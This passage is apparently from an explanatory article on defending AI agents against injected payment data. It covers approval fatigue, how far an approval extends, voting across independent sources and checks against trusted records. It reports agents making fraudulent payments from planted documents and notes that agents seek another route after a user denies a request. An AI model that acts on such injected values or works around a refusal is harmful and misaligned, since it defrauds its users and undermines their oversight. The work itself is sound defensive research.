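| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
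| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped people reject unsafe requests. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two designs was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real users would probably do worse, since they see many more requests and very few attacks.

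The summary of consequences also has to be accurate. In a separate test, the monitor that supplies it detected 89.2 per cent of violations, so a reviewer would sometimes see a reassuring summary of an unsafe action.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent said this. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, as 70 per cent of those aware of a security or privacy problem approved actions this way, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

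Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. According to Hyrax, in a more telling test, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 89 per cent. Anthropic was promoting the classifier as an alternative to manual approval, so an independent test would be useful.

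Reports of real damage also show the effects of poor review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do.

Most of these studies concern commands and actions rather than account numbers, but they suggest that an assistant should rarely ask for Alice's approval. When it does, it should show her the value, its source and what will happen if she agrees.

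### Approving an item or its author

An approval can cover a single item or everything its author writes. GitHub's approval labels and reactions apply to one item and don't change the author's trust level. Adding someone to the trusted list also covers anything they post later, until a maintainer removes them from the list or blocks them.

Approving an author also approves whatever that author sends later. If Alice approves only the account number on her plumber's March invoice, that number may stay approved, but a different number on his April invoice needs a new check. If she approves the plumber, the April number is accepted without a check, even if a thief has taken over his email account.

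People will be tempted to approve authors, for example by choosing "always" when PFI warns them about a source, because it saves time and may reduce approval fatigue. Wang and colleagues warn that such choices gradually widen what an agent may do, and that no current product has a principled way to narrow it again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. If Alice has approved ten of the plumber's messages, a program should not treat that as a reason to trust his eleventh.

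Refusals need a clear scope too. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. If Alice rejects an account number, the assistant might find a second one in another untrusted email, so she needs a way to refuse the whole payment.

### Agreement between independent sources

Pandey and colleagues would accept an untrusted value without asking anyone if enough independent sources agree on it. Suppose N sources report who the payee is, and an attacker controls at most k of them. At least N − k sources are honest and give the true name, while at most k give a false one. The program accepts a name only if at least N − k sources support it and no other name has that much support. A false name can't reach the threshold if k < N − k, which is the same as

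N > 2k.

Three sources are therefore enough to find the right name when an attacker controls one of them, and five are enough when the attacker controls two. With fewer sources, the program can require them all to agree and ask a person if they don't. It then makes a mistake only if the attacker controls every source, but a single source that disagrees can delay the payment.

The guarantee fails if the sources copy each other. For example, a country's sanctions list may repeat entries from the United Nations list, and an attacker who changes the UN list changes both. Pandey and colleagues therefore count how many sources an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence. Let Dᵢ be the set of sources on which the i-th piece of evidence depends. The count is

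m = min |X|, over all sets X that share at least one member with every Dᵢ.

Here D₁ is {UN} and D₂ is {country, UN}. The set {UN} overlaps with both, so m = 1 and the two lists count as one source.

Independent evidence was scarce. Of 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, only about 15 per cent appeared to have three or more independent sources, and about three-quarters had one. These figures are optimistic, because some of the remaining sources may still share data. Pandey and colleagues also looked for evidence of where 450 software packages from the npm registry came from. Sixteen per cent seemed to have three independent sources, but none did, because two of the three always depended on GitHub.

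The method worked well when there was enough evidence. In a simulated payment task, five models each faced 54 attacks in which one of five documents was false. As ordinary agents, four of the models made the fraudulent payment in 72 to 100 per cent of the attacks, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it in none. With the voting rule, no model made a wrong payment, and the program needlessly refused at most 3.8 per cent of the payments in runs without an attack. With only 54 attacks per model, the true failure rate could still be about 5 per cent. The same model read all five documents, so a systematic reading error could also affect every vote.

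The test made checking easier by supplying five documents for each payment, but Pandey and colleagues treat the account number as a field that usually has only one source. They prove that no rule can safely accept a value from a single source that might be corrupt, so the program needs a trusted record to compare the value with.

PerMIT applies a similar idea to shared memory, making a note available without further checks once enough users or their agents have approved it. In its simulations, the risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Ten approvals by agents running the same model are therefore weaker evidence than ten by different people.

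### Matching values against records

Ordinary code can compare untrusted content with a trusted record. Pandey and colleagues accept an account number only if the bank confirms that it belongs to the named payee and the account is on the company's list of vetted accounts. Both checks are necessary. When they removed the vetted list in an experiment, a fraudster could pass by using an account in a matching name. The untrusted content must not be able to add entries to the list, or an attacker could forge the evidence, as happened with the planted payee line.

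The code checks that the invoice amount doesn't exceed what the buyer authorised, plus a small tolerance. This limits the loss but doesn't show that the bill is correct. If Alice agreed to pay up to £200 and the work came to £150, a bill for £200 would still pass.

Pandey and colleagues also tested a simpler set of rules based on approved vendors, known accounts and a maximum amount. These rules allowed unsafe payments up to 18 per cent of the time, because some false values satisfied them, and blocked every legitimate payee who wasn't already on the list. A list of vetted accounts is therefore most useful for regular suppliers, and works best when the code also checks that Alice owes that supplier money.

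When Alice first hires the plumber, her bank has no earlier payment to compare, and there may be no other source for his account number. She can call him on the number she used to book him, ask him to read out the account number, and approve it together with the amount. When his next invoice arrives, the code can compare its account number with the one she confirmed, and prompt her again only if the number differs or the amount is more than she agreed to pay.
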